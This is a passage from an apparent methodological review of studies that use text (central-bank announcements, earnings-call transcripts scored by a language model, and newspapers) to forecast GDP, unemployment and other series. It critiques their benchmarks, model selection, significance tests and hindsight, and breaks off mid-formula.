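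The stock-index study allows a rough estimate of how much the search over models improved the results. Feuerriegel and Gordon report that, for the DAX two years ahead, the errors of the text models with dimensionality reduction had a standard deviation of 2.2 percent of their average. By luck alone, the best of 63 equally good models would beat the average by about 2.3 standard deviations, or about 5 percent. The 2.2 percent figure may be unreliable, because the same passage describes a figure as "lowered" when it rises from 0.183 to 0.782. The reported gain for the DAX is 16.5 percent on the default announcements, so the search explains at most a modest part of it, and the weak benchmark is a much bigger problem.

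The search matters more for smaller gains. The bond-yield gain on English announcements is only 4 percent and the inflation gain 7 percent. If the models for these series differ about as much as those for the DAX, picking the best one afterwards could produce most or all of these gains. Trying three sets of announcements and two cleaning methods adds more chances of finding a gain by luck.

The simplest remedy is to choose one text model by its error within the fitting period and score only that one. Another is to report every model and use Halbert White's "reality check" (2000), which estimates how often the best of so many models would beat the benchmark by chance. Feuerriegel and Gordon cite White's paper, but they do so when explaining that they did not filter the announcements by hand. They list more rigorous model selection as future research.

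### Overlapping forecasts and significance

The published p-value for unemployment at 24 months is 0.000, but this result is less conclusive than it looks because the forecasts overlap. The 104-month test period contains only four non-overlapping two-year spans. If the outcomes run only from mid-2010 to April 2016, there are about 70 forecasts and not quite three such spans.

If d(t) is the difference between the two squared errors on date t, and there are T forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is

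DM = average of d / √(V/T)

V = γ0 + 2·(γ1 + γ2 + ... + γ23)

where γ0 is the variance of d and γk is the covariance between values of d that are k months apart. The covariances run up to γ23 because 24-month forecasts overlap if they are up to 23 months apart. For one-month forecasts, V is just γ0.

Leaving out the covariances can make the standard error far too small. Suppose the correlation between values of d falls evenly from 1 when they are 0 months apart to 0 when they are 24 months apart. V is then 24 times γ0, and the correct standard error is nearly five times the simple one. A statistic of 5 under the simple formula would have a p-value below one in a million, but the corrected statistic would be about 1, with a p-value of 0.16.

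Testers commonly use two corrections. Because the estimated covariances can add up to a negative V, which is impossible, Whitney Newey and Kenneth West proposed giving the more distant ones smaller weights, which guarantees that V is not negative. Their estimate tends to be too low when the correlation is strong. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a further adjustment for small samples. They multiply the statistic by

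√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/T) / T]

and compare the result with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With 24-month forecasts, this factor is 0.77 for 104 forecasts and 0.66 for 70. In the smaller sample, a statistic of 2.0 becomes 1.33, and its one-sided p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.09.

Neither study reports whether its test allows for overlap between forecast periods. Feuerriegel and Gordon's test may not, since they give a p-value of 0.001 for the 4 percent gain for bond yields at 24 months. So small a gain would rarely produce such a low p-value over only three two-year spans, although it could if the gain were very steady.

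These corrections can't fix the weak benchmark. The unemployment gain might well remain significant after all of them, because the benchmark's forecasts were too high throughout the period and the text model's were less so, but it would still be a gain over a forecast that nobody needed to use.

### Revised figures

The studies appear to use revised figures, but this probably matters much less at 24 months than the choice of benchmark. The OECD series last updated in November 2025 gives German unemployment of 6.58 percent for 2010 and 4.36 percent for 2015, compared with 7.07 and 4.69 percent in Feuerriegel and Gordon. The two sources agree almost exactly for 2005. If these are versions of the same series, the revisions of 0.3 to 0.5 points are several times the typical error of a one-month forecast and could change which model is most accurate at that horizon, but they are small compared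 with the 3.42-point error at 24 months.

Dated snapshots of the data would help most for GDP, because its figures are revised after publication. A model fitted in 2008 on the figures then available would have started from different numbers than those in today's data. Bond yields and stock indices are market prices and are not revised in this way.

### What survives

Still, many text models beat the benchmark at 24 months, so one lucky model cannot explain the gains. For unemployment, the best models using word counts, semantic features and semantic paths had errors of 2.30, 2.47 and 2.78, all well below the benchmark's 3.42, and the versions with lemmatization or other languages also beat it. In the stock-index study, every group of text models beat the benchmark two years ahead for all three indices. Some feature of the announcements clearly distinguished the years after 2008 from the years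 before. This feature may have reflected economic news or merely the passage of time, and models with the same inputs would agree in either case.

The inflation result is harder to dismiss. The benchmark, an AR6 model with an error of 0.75, did about as well as the historical mean, so it was not a weak benchmark. Forecasts using the text had errors between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on the language and the cleaning method. The gain is small, and the larger gains appeared only after several alternatives were tried, but no obvious simple forecast does as well.

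For industrial production at 24 months, forecasts based on the German announcements beat all three simple forecasts in the table, but those based on the English ones did worse than a no-change forecast. Production was close to its pre-crisis level for most of the test period. Assuming a return to the 2007 average of 107.6 would have given an RMSE of about 1.3 for 2011 to 2015, although that assumption looks much safer now than it did in 2009.

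The 12-month gain for industrial production holds up better. On yearly averages for 2010 to 2015, a no-change forecast has an error of about 5.5, compared with 5.06 for the English announcements and 4.25 for the German ones. The true no-change error is probably larger, because the yearly calculation leaves out the second half of 2009, when a forecast based on production a year earlier would have been far too high. The text therefore beat a reasonable simple forecast at a horizon where managers' plans could plausibly matter. For unemployment at 12 months, a no-change forecast has an error of about 0.63, lower than the published benchmark (1.11) and the best text model (1.45).

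### A checklist for a fair test

A tester who wants to know whether text helps two years ahead could do the following:

1. Choose the series, horizon and main benchmark before looking at any results from the test period.
2. Include the no-change forecast, the historical mean and the latest value plus its average past change alongside the AR models, and refit everything at each forecast date.
3. Fit the models to the change over the full 24 months. Add the latest value afterwards if readers want a level.
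4. Drop every fitting row whose outcome was still unknown on the forecast date.
5. Pick one text model using only the fitting period, or report them all and adjust the p-value for the search.
6. Use figures as first published for both the text models and the benchmarks, and state which version counts as the outcome.
7. Allow for 23 months of overlap in the significance test, and report how many separate two-year spans the test period contains.
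8. Show the errors year by year, so that readers can see whether one recession produced the gain.
9. Replace the words with a simple count of the months and run the test again. If the accuracy stays the same, the words were only marking time.

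## Regressions that link text to later growth

Many studies of text and the economy fit a regression to the whole sample and test whether text in one quarter is associated with growth in later quarters, holding other predictors fixed. They do not produce forecasts that could be scored against a no-change forecast. Some find links that last ten or even fourteen quarters, much longer than one would expect from the German backtests.

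### One regression per horizon

The researcher chooses a horizon of h quarters and fits

ln[Y(t+h) / Y(t−1)] = a + b·S(t) + c1·X1(t) + c2·X2(t) + ... + error

Y is the indicator, S(t) is the text score for quarter t, and the X variables are other predictors, such as interest rates and past growth. The left side is approximately the growth rate between quarter t−1 and quarter t+h, starting from t−1 because the figure for quarter t is not out yet. The coefficient b is the extra growth associated with a score one unit higher when the X variables are the same. The researcher repeats the regression for each horizon.

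A significant b shows that the text and later growth moved together in the sample, but not that a forecaster would have gained from using the text. The researcher estimates b from every outcome in the sample, including those a forecaster would not yet have seen. R², the share of the variation in growth that the equation explains, also cannot fall when the researcher adds a predictor. With 72 quarters, eight coefficients and an R² of 0.45, adding a column of random numbers would raise R² by about 0.9 percentage points on average.

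Even one month of hindsight can greatly improve a model's fit. In *Understanding the Excess Bond Premium*, Benson, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used front-page Wall Street Journal news to track the excess bond premium, the part of companies' borrowing costs that measured default risk does not explain. Their lasso typically kept about two thirds of 180 news topics. When they re-estimated the topic weights each month with that month's premium included, news explained 78 percent of the premium's variation from 1988 onward. With weights from the month before, it explained 45 percent.

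### A score from earnings calls

The study of managers' optimism by Jha and colleagues has the longest horizons of this kind for the whole economy. It uses 149,720 transcripts of earnings calls from 2006 to 2023, and a language model does the scoring:

1. Split each transcript into parts of at most 2,500 words. A typical call has about 7,500 words, so it makes three parts.
2. Give each part to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and ask whether the firm expects its optimism about the US economy to rise or fall over the coming quarter. The model must answer from the text alone and choose among five answers, from "increase substantially" to "decrease substantially", or reply that the text has no relevant information.
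3. Turn the answers into 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. A part with no relevant information also gets 0.
4. Average the parts of each call, then average across all firms in the quarter, giving each firm the same weight.

If the answers for the three parts of a call are "increase", "no change" and "no information", the call scores 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The national average, which Jha and colleagues call the AI Economy Score, has a mean of −0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.022. It presumably varies so little because many parts score zero. A part scores zero both when it contains no information about the economy and when it contains a firm expectation of no change.

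The model also had to give a one-sentence reason for each choice. Among the reasons for rising optimism, 35 percent concerned financial performance and growth prospects, 32 percent consumer demand, and only 16 percent the state of the economy. The score therefore seems to reflect how business is going more than what managers think about GDP.

In their regressions, Jha and colleagues control for four past values of GDP growth and three financial variables: the term spread (the gap between ten-year and three-month Treasury yields), the real federal funds rate (the US central bank's short-term rate after inflation), and the GZ spread (an index of corporate credit spreads). These controls are better than those in the German studies, which used only past values.

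These predictors explain 45.4 percent of the variation in GDP growth up to the next quarter without the score and 49.3 percent with it. The improvement in forecast errors is modest, since the typical error falls by 3.6 percent, or by about 3 percent after allowing for the extra coefficient. The coefficient on the score is 0.340, so a score one standard deviation higher goes with GDP about 0.75 percent higher in the next quarter than it would otherwise be. The coefficient is 0.625 when the regression leaves out the GZ credit spread, so the score and the spread contain much of the same information.

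A few extreme quarters probably have a large influence on these numbers. In the middle half of the sample, growth over the two quarters from t−1 to t+1 was between 0.6 and 1.5 percent. If growth followed a bell curve, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, but the actual figure is 1.9. Most of the variation must therefore come from the financial crisis and the pandemic. Because growth is measured from t−1, it also includes the quarter in which the managers spoke. Those who spoke in May 2020 already knew that output had collapsed, and the regression counts that quarter's fall as growth predicted by the score. This would have been useful to a forecaster who didn't yet have the official figure, but it describes the present.

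### How long the link lasts

The table gives the coefficients on the score from the regression with all controls. Coefficients in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Quarters ahead | GDP | Industrial production | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.508 | (0.540) | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.595 | 0.662 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.680 | 0.757 | 0.222 |
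| 4 | (0.219) | (0.547) | 0.722 | 0.269 |
| 6 | (0.070) | (0.699) | 0.579 | 0.298 |
| 8 | – | (0.558) | 0.532 | (0.272) |
| 10 | – | 0.759 | 0.492 | (0.276) |

According to the study's abstract, the score is linked to growth in GDP, production and employment up to ten quarters ahead. In the tables, the link with GDP lasts only four quarters, and at the fourth it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The GZ spread remains a strong predictor of GDP at all six horizons. The score's link with employment lasts longest and is significant from two to ten quarters ahead. Its links with production and wages are weaker beyond six quarters, though the coefficient for production is significant at ten quarters.

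These horizons are easy to misread because every regression measures growth from quarter t−1, so growth over ten quarters includes growth over the first three. If the score predicted growth only in the next three quarters, its coefficient would rise over those quarters and then stay flat, but it could remain significant for years.

Subtracting neighboring coefficients shows how the score relates to growth between the two horizons, though only approximately, because each longer horizon loses about one quarter's data. For GDP, the coefficient falls from 0.504 at two quarters to 0.219 at four, so a high score went with slightly slower growth in the third and fourth quarters. For employment, it peaks at 0.757 after three quarters and declines to 0.492 after ten. The coefficient for production hardly changes between the third quarter and the tenth, and the one for wages levels off after about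 six. The score is therefore informative about growth over the next two or three quarters (somewhat longer for wages), and the later coefficients mostly reflect that early growth.

A better forecast of the first three quarters can still improve a forecast of the level of employment two years from now, because that level includes the growth in those quarters. But the benefit shrinks as shocks accumulate in the second year, and it is not evidence that managers' remarks contain news about events two years away.

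Jha and colleagues extend the horizon by asking the model 14 questions, on topics including the economy, revenue, wages, employees, production, prices and investment. To combine the answers, they regress each firm's sales on its 14 scores from the quarter before, using only data from earlier quarters, and apply the resulting weights to the national scores. Revenue gets the largest weight (0.110), followed by wages (0.087). Customer demand and the cost of capital get weights close to zero.

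For GDP, the coefficient on this weighted score is 0.185 at one quarter, 0.306 at three, 0.238 at eight, 0.183 at twelve and 0.289 at fourteen. It is no longer significant after that. The weighted score has a different scale, so these numbers are not comparable with those in the table. Again, nearly all of the rise comes in the first three quarters.

The significance of the 14-quarter result is also doubtful. The sample contains fewer than five non-overlapping 15-quarter spans, and the Newey–West correction for the weighted score allows for only two quarters of overlap, so the t-statistics are probably too large.

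The industry results are more interesting for long horizons. Jha and colleagues average the score within each of 19 sectors and predict the sector's own GDP, controlling for the national score. The coefficient rises from 0.135 at two quarters to 0.187 at four, 0.252 at eight and 0.390 at twelve, then falls to 0.330 at sixteen, so here the growth does continue into the second and third years. Managers may well foresee a long expansion or decline in their sector, but a slow trend could produce the same pattern if managers are cheerful throughout a long boom. In either case, the score predicts which sectors will grow faster than others, and much of that difference cancels out in national GDP.

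### Checks on the score

To test whether the language model measures only tone, Jha and colleagues add a tone score based on the Loughran–McDonald word lists to the regression. Tone is not significant at any horizon, while the AI Economy Score keeps a next-quarter coefficient of 0.392. Adding the interest spread on traded corporate loans doesn't remove the link either. The choice of language model matters more than these controls. The score from Llama 3, a small open model, explains 20.7 percent of next-quarter growth when the GZ spread is left out, compared with 44.8 percent for GPT-3.5. With GPT-5 mini, the link to GDP lasts only two quarters.

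Professional forecasts are a harder test. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for their GDP forecasts each quarter. In a regression with the two interest-rate variables and past growth, including the median forecast for the next quarter gives an R² of 0.338, and including the AI Economy Score instead gives 0.448. When both are included, the coefficient on the survey falls from 0.680 to 0.027, while the coefficient on the score barely falls. This is impressive, but the score's weight in the regression is chosen with hindsight, and a few pandemic quarters dominate the sample. The survey's weak performance may be specific to those years.

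Another worry is that a language model trained on data up to September 2021 may have learned from that data what happened after a call in 2008. Jha and colleagues have another model paraphrase a random 15 percent of the transcripts without names, products, numbers or dates, and then remove any of these details that remain. They use GPT-5 nano, a small model, to guess the company, and discard the 34.7 percent of transcripts for which it guesses correctly. The score from the rest, about a tenth of the full sample, is still significant, and R² with all the controls is 0.491, almost the same as before. *Harnessing Generative AI for Economic Insights* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the test, in which the coefficient was 0.356 after masking alone.

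The test is less strict for GDP than it looks, because a model can predict that the economy is about to shrink from the year alone, without identifying the company. A discussion of failing banks or closed stores can reveal the year even if the transcript contains no dates, so discarding the transcripts whose company the model could name does not remove this risk.

Calls made after the model's training data ends offer a cleaner check. Only 12 quarters were available, from 2022 to 2024, which is too few for a GDP regression, so Jha and colleagues test whether managers' outlook for their own firm predicts that firm's sales and value added (sales minus the cost of goods sold). It does, for one to four quarters:

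| Quarters ahead | Sales | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.057 |

All eight coefficients are significant. The first sales coefficient is about half the full-sample value of 0.245, although the controls differ somewhat. So the model does extract information about companies from their calls, though perhaps less than the full sample suggests. But this test covers about 19,000 firm-quarters of company results over at most a year, and its prompt asks a different question. The GDP result and all results beyond four quarters remain untested on new data.

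Knowing who is speaking could in principle improve the score. When Jha and colleagues sort firms by how their past outlooks compared with actual GDP growth, the calls of habitually pessimistic firms predict GDP best during crises. Calls from firms with a narrower range of businesses or locations are also more informative. These regressions have up to 79,511 firm-level observations, but every firm in a quarter shares the same GDP figure, so the effective sample is about 70 quarters with two recessions.

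### Recession coverage and impulse responses

The other common design is a vector autoregression, or VAR, which extends the AR model to several series at once. Each series has its own equation, with past values of all the series on the right-hand side. Take a monthly VAR with only two series, the amount of recession news n and industrial production y, both as deviations from their usual levels:

n(t) = 0.8·n(t−1) + u(t)

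y(t) = 0.9·y(t−1) − 0.2·n(t−1) + v(t)

An impulse response is the path that the equations predict after a single surprise. Suppose recession news jumps by one unit this month and no other surprise follows. Compared with what it would have been without the jump, production is unchanged this month, 0.2 percent lower next month and 0.34 percent lower the month after. The gap peaks at 0.54 percent after six months and shrinks to 0.15 percent after 24 months. The 24-month figure comes from applying one-month equations 24 times, so its accuracy depends on those monthly relations holding throughout.

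The result also depends on the order of the variables, because surprises in the two series usually arrive together. Suppose that production is typically 0.5 percent lower than expected in months when recession news is one unit higher than expected. The data can't show which came first within the month, and both orderings fit the data equally well, so the researcher has to choose. If news comes first, the whole 0.5 percent counts as a response to news, and production falls by as much as 0.82 percent, after four months. If production comes first, only the part of the news surprise that the production surprise doesn't explain counts as a news shock, and the largest fall is 0.54 percent, after six months.

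Bybee and colleagues apply this method to their 180 topics from Wall Street Journal articles published between 1984 and 2017. They find that "recession" is the topic that best explains output and employment. Its share of the news was above 1.6 percent at the end of 2008. In their VAR, a rise in recession coverage from its 5th to its 95th percentile, roughly from a very calm month to a crisis, is followed by a fall in industrial production of 1.99 percent after 17 months and in employment of 0.92 percent after 20 months. According to Macro Hive's *Unlocking Textual Data Through Machine Learning Methods*, share prices are about 7 percent lower after two years, and recession coverage predicts output better than the stock market does.

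This is some of the better evidence that text contains information about the economy more than a year ahead. However, the dates mark the low points, so most of the decline comes before them. A VAR that reaches its low at 17 months predicts rising production from month 18 on.

The sample, which runs from 1984 to 2017, also includes only three US recessions. Bybee and colleagues chose the recession topic from 180 candidates because it fitted this period and then measured its effect over the same period, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The fall in share prices is another reason for caution, because a two-year decline after public news is hard to explain except by a rise in risk or by chance. Leland Bybee told The Journalist's Resource that a real-time model that included other news sources "would be the Holy Grail".

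Jha and colleagues also run a VAR with consumption, business investment, GDP, inflation, the AI Economy Score, stock returns, the ten-year Treasury yield and the federal funds rate. After an unexpected one-standard-deviation rise in the score, consumption and output climb to about 2 percentage points above trend, and investment to about 6, over the next 20 quarters. These effects are larger and last much longer than those in the separate regressions, where GDP was about 1.1 percent higher after two quarters and 0.15 percent higher after six.

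The choice of variables probably explains some of the difference. The VAR has no credit spread, although adding one to the next-quarter regression cut the score's coefficient almost in half. If the variables are in the order listed, stock returns come after the score. A crash in share prices that frightened managers in the same quarter would then count as a shock to managers' expectations, so the VAR could not show that managers knew more than the market. Putting GDP before the score is the cautious choice because it removes whatever managers had simply observed about current output. Each equation also estimates 17 coefficients from about 70 quarters of data.

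### Newspaper sentiment since 1850

All these studies cover few recessions, and the remedy is a longer sample. *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment* (van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues, 2024) has the longest, with about 2 billion articles from 13,000 local American newspapers. Its sentiment series runs from 1850 to 2020, and its annual GDP regressions span more than thirty recessions.

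They first find the words that newspapers use in the same contexts as "economy". They then score each word by its closeness to a short list of positive words, such as "boom" and "profit", and negative ones, such as "recession" and "layoff". Finally, they measure how similar each page is to the scored vocabulary and average the results by quarter. Because newspapers have become more negative in general since 1980, they also remove the part of economic sentiment that moves with sentiment in the rest of the news. The resulting series has no trend, which is an advantage for long-horizon work. From 1980 on, its correlation with the University of Michigan's survey of consumers is 0.71.

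A one-unit rise in sentiment goes with growth in GDP per person about 1.9 points higher in the following year. The relation is positive in each part of the sample, but its strength varies:

| Period | Coefficient on last year's change in sentiment | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1914 | 2.26 | 1.51 |
| 1915–1980 | 2.33 | 2.01 |
| 1981–2017 | 1.11 | 2.65 |

The earliest result could be chance, since significance at the 5 percent level requires a t-statistic of about 2. The GDP estimates for the 19th century are rough, which would weaken any relation. The link between newspaper sentiment and next year's growth is durable but small. Over the whole period, sentiment raises the adjusted R² (which includes a penalty for extra predictors) from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers the typical error by about 2 percent.

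Van Binsbergen and colleagues regress quarterly growth from 1947 to 2019 on the last five quarterly changes in sentiment, past growth and the term spread. The coefficients on the changes one and three quarters earlier are 0.250 and 0.223, both significant. The coefficient on the change four quarters earlier is 0.151, which is not significant, and the fifth is about zero. Because the outcome is growth in a single quarter, these coefficients don't include growth from earlier quarters, unlike those for the earnings calls. They still suggest that sentiment helps predict growth over a similar horizon of up to about a year.

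In contrast to the earnings-call study, the survey of professional forecasters strongly predicts next-quarter growth between 1969 and 2019 (a coefficient of 0.875) and remains a strong predictor when sentiment is added. Adding sentiment raises the adjusted R² slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. Because this sample covers fifty years and ends before the pandemic, it is probably a better guide than the earnings-call study to how much newspapers or managers can add to what economists already know.

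van Binsbergen and colleagues also separate news about the future from news about the present, and only the first predicts GDP. They find that sentiment predicts employment and spending on services but not business investment, and it has at most a weak relation to industrial production. That is nearly the reverse of the German backtest, where text helped most with industrial production, and of the earnings-call VAR, where investment responded most. The difference may lie in the texts. Company managers decide on investment, while local newspapers have more to do with the mood of households and small employers.

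In their interpretation, short-lived swings in sentiment lead people to spend a little more on everyday goods and firms to hire for the short term. News about future technology should raise investment, but they see no sign of that. If they are right, newspaper sentiment mostly measures mood, and its effect on growth should disappear long before two years.

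## Out-of-sample comparisons with stronger benchmarks

Five studies since 2020 use backtests to avoid the hindsight of whole-sample regressions. Most of them compare text with benchmarks that are harder to beat than a series' own past values. These benchmarks include business surveys, an index of financial stress, professional forecasters and FRED-MD, a large collection of economic indicators.

FRED-MD, which McCracken and Ng introduced in 2016, has become the usual data set for testing new forecasting methods on the US economy. It contains over 100 monthly series on output, income, jobs, housing, credit, interest rates, prices and the stock market. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps the old versions, so researchers can test a method with the figures as they stood on each forecast date. Because FRED-MD includes interest rates and share prices, a text model that improves on it must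 contain information that the monthly values of these market prices do not.

Ellingsen and colleagues compare news with FRED-MD for ordinary forecasts. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Tail Risk in Real Time* (Adämmer, Prüser and Schüssler, 2023) makes the same comparison for unusually good and bad months. *Economic forecasting with German newspaper articles* (Berger and Wintter, 2024) compares a German newspaper with business surveys. Isler studies American company filings, and *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* uses Canadian newspapers.

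The table orders their results by horizon. As before, a relative error below 1 means that the forecasts using text were more accurate than the benchmark. Ellingsen and colleagues' figures are for forecasts made at the end of the first month of a quarter, and the Canadian figures are for a combination of all the study's models.

| Horizon | Study and test period | Target | Benchmark | Relative error |
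|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Berger and Wintter, 2000–2021 | 12 German series | Business surveys | below 1 for industrial production, consumer prices and the DAX |
| 1 month | Adämmer and colleagues, 1999–2021 | Extreme outcomes of four US series | FRED-MD without news | below 1 in many cases |
| Current quarter | Ellingsen and colleagues, 1996–2020 | US GDP growth | AR model | 0.98 |
| 1 quarter | Ellingsen and colleagues | US GDP growth | AR model | 0.97 |
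| 1 quarter | Isler, about 2015–2024 | Worst 5% of US GDP growth | Financial conditions index | 0.69 |
| 1 quarter | *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight*, 2003–2023 | Canadian GDP growth | Random walk | 0.66 |
| 2 quarters | Ellingsen and colleagues | US GDP growth | AR model | 0.97 |
| 4 quarters | Adämmer and colleagues | Extreme outcomes of four US series | FRED-MD without news | below 1, mainly for bad outcomes |
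| 4 quarters | *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* | Canadian GDP growth | Random walk | 0.73 |
| 8 quarters | *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* | Canadian GDP growth | Random walk | 0.71 |

The ratio for Canadian GDP eight quarters ahead is much lower than the ratio for American GDP in the current quarter, even though forecasting gets harder as the horizon grows. Most of that difference comes from the benchmark.

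### News against a hundred indicators

Ellingsen and colleagues forecast the growth of US GDP, consumption and business investment in the current quarter and one and two quarters ahead. They fit separate models to their 80 Dow Jones news topics and to FRED-MD, using the same three learning methods and the same MIDAS treatment of monthly data. Neither set of models includes past values of the target, so the comparison is only between the two kinds of predictor. At the end of a quarter's first month, the previous quarter's figure isn't yet available, so even the current-quarter forecast is two quarters ahead of the latest known figure.

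For consumption, the best news model beat the best FRED-MD model in seven of the nine combinations of horizon and month, in most cases significantly at the 10 percent level. For investment, FRED-MD did better in all nine. For GDP, the news models usually had slightly lower errors, but none of the differences was significant.

Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that households, which make most decisions about consumption, get their view of the economy from the news, while professionals decide on investment. Van Binsbergen and colleagues similarly found that sentiment in local newspapers predicted spending on services but not business investment. Ellingsen and colleagues' explanation is less obvious for the Dow Jones archive, since Dow Jones writes mainly for people in business and finance.

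The next table compares the best news model with an AR model and with the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, again for forecasts made at the end of the first month.

| Target | Benchmark | Current quarter | 1 quarter | 2 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | AR model | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Consumption | Professional forecasters | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Investment | AR model | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
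| Investment | Professional forecasters | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| GDP | AR model | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GDP | Professional forecasters | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.14 |

The consumption gain over the AR model is significant at every horizon. The GDP gain is 2 or 3 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. (These are the best of three news models, picked afterwards, but the random forest was best 85 percent of the time, so the picking matters much less than it did in the German backtests.)

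The professionals had lower errors than the news models in all 27 comparisons, counting the forecasts made in the second and third months. In the earnings-call regressions, by contrast, the professional forecast became almost irrelevant once managers' optimism was in the equation. The two results come from different texts and different tests, and only the Dow Jones test scored the forecasts on later data. The professionals' lead for consumption is mostly not significant, and nearly all of their current-quarter lead for consumption comes from the 2008–2009 recession. For GDP, their lead shrinks from 39 percent to 14 percent as the horizon grows. This is probably not much evidence of foresight in the news, because everyone's growth forecasts move toward the average at longer horizons and the experts' advantage fades as a result.

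Ellingsen and colleagues also average the six forecasts from the news and FRED-MD models, weighting them by past accuracy. For forecasts made in the first month of the quarter, the news models together got more than 70 percent of the weight for consumption and more than 50 percent for GDP during most of the period from 2002 on. Even for investment, they got over 20 percent at one and two quarters ahead.

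These weights can be large even when combining the forecasts improves accuracy only slightly. Two equally accurate forecasts each get a weight of one half, however similar they are. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the mean squared error by 5 percent and the RMSE by only 2.5 percent. For investment, the best forecasts still came from FRED-MD alone.

The timing of the gains is more encouraging, because news did relatively better at the start of a quarter and at one and two quarters ahead. As new official figures arrived between the first and third months of a quarter, one of the FRED-MD models cut its error for current consumption by about 20 percent, while the news models hardly improved. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that news is more forward-looking than the indicators, and they cite a similar pattern in research by Ardia, Bluteau and Boudt on US industrial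 production. The pattern may also arise because the indicators lose their predictive value quickly and news has less of it to begin with.

Results at two quarters may not hold at eight, because the topics that help the forecasts do not stay useful for long. In a lasso model for consumption that combined both data sets, a news topic had about a 1 percent chance of staying among the selected predictors for up to 15 quarters, and an economic indicator had more than three times that chance. This is a problem for two-year forecasts, which have to rely on relations that are at least two years old.

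### The worst months and quarters

An average forecast can miss the thing a finance ministry or central bank worries about most, which is how bad the next recession might be. A tail forecast gives a value q that the outcome should fall below only rarely, for instance 5 percent of the time. RMSE is no use for scoring it. The usual measure is the quantile or "pinball" loss, which for the worst 5 percent is

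0.05·(y − q) if the outcome y is above q

0.95·(q − y) if the outcome y is below q

Suppose the forecast is a 5 percent chance that growth will fall below −1 percent. If growth turns out to be 2 percent, the loss is 0.15. If it is −4 percent, the loss is 2.85, which is 19 times as large even though both outcomes are 3 points from −1 percent. A forecaster could avoid the large penalty by always predicting very low growth, but would then incur the small one in every normal quarter.

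Adämmer and colleagues forecast US employment, industrial production, inflation and consumer sentiment for the current month and the next. They start with 98 FRED-MD indicators, in the versions available on each date, and add 80 topics from 793,013 articles in The New York Times and The Washington Post. They build a third set of predictors by multiplying each article's topic shares by its tone. The topics come from a variant of LDA that allows subjects such as inflation and commodity prices to appear together.

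Adding the news improved many forecasts, mainly for very good and very bad outcomes and much less for the middle of the distribution. Adding tone improved them further. Ellingsen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adjusting the topics for tone made consumption forecasts worse. They used the Harvard word list, whose problems with financial text Loughran and McDonald documented, while Adämmer and colleagues used a list made for economic news. The different word lists could plausibly explain the different results, though the studies differ in other ways too.

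Ridge regression, which keeps all the predictors with small weights, did best among the linear methods, so the useful information seems to be spread across many weak predictors. Methods that allow for thresholds and curves did better still, especially for production and for strong employment. News added less to these methods than to the linear ones. Adämmer and colleagues think news may have partly made up for what the linear models could not represent, so a better model of the ordinary data might achieve some of the gain from adding text.

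They also checked whether hindsight improved the forecasts. Their topics use only vocabulary from before August 1999, which excludes words like "Brexit" and "COVID". Letting the model use words from the whole period didn't improve the forecasts overall. Using only news from the last week of each month didn't help either.

They repeated the tests at six and twelve months, and these results matter most for long horizons. News seemed to contribute even more there, particularly for low employment, low production and high inflation. This counts in favor of text, since the model already included FRED-MD. But only about 13 of the 269 test months belong to the worst 5 percent, and the recessions of 2008–2009 and 2020 must account for many of those.

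The same shortage is worse in Isler's study, which uses the tone of 10-K and 10-Q filings to forecast the worst 5 percent of US GDP growth one quarter ahead. The benchmark is the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, a weekly measure of stress in financial markets. The average loss is 31 percent lower with tone than with the index (0.889 versus 1.296, p = 0.077). In recession quarters it is 12 percent lower (12.996 versus 14.735), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.251).

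Isler lists the recessions of 2001, 2008–2009 and 2020 among the periods scored, but the first two seem to fall before the first forecast. The filings begin in 1994, tone growth needs a filing from the year before, and each model uses 80 quarters of data, so the first forecast can hardly come before 2015. That leaves about 40 quarters up to the end of 2024. The reported losses are consistent with this. An average loss of 0.889 over 40 quarters gives a total of about 36. Two recession quarters with a loss of 13 each account for 26 of that, so a third with the same loss would exceed the total.

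If so, the first half of 2020 accounts for nearly three quarters of the tone model's total loss but only about a fifth of its advantage over the index. The rest of the advantage comes from quarters outside recessions, when the tone model's forecasts must have been less needlessly pessimistic than the index's.

The comparison leaves out the simplest tail forecast, the 5th percentile of past growth, which plays the same role here as the historical mean does for ordinary forecasts. It would be a useful check because in Isler's own charts tighter financial conditions have little extra effect on the worst outcomes, so the index may be a weak benchmark. Isler also tried four lag lengths and four window sizes and reports the combination that forecast best in the test period. Across five ways of cleaning the filings, the gain ranged from 20 to 31 percent, with p-values between 0.075 and 0.087.

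### A German newspaper against business surveys

Berger and Wintter use 346,756 articles from the economics section of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich daily, from 1992 to 2021. They compare their newspaper indicators with monthly surveys by the OECD and by the Ifo Institute, a German research institute that asks companies about their business. A forecaster can compute a newspaper indicator on the day the month ends, without running a survey.

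They sort the articles into 60 topics, fit the topic model to articles from 1992 to 1999 and update it every year. They then forecast twelve German series one month ahead for the 264 months from 2000 to 2021 with

Y(t+1) = a + b·Y(t−1) + c·x(t) + error

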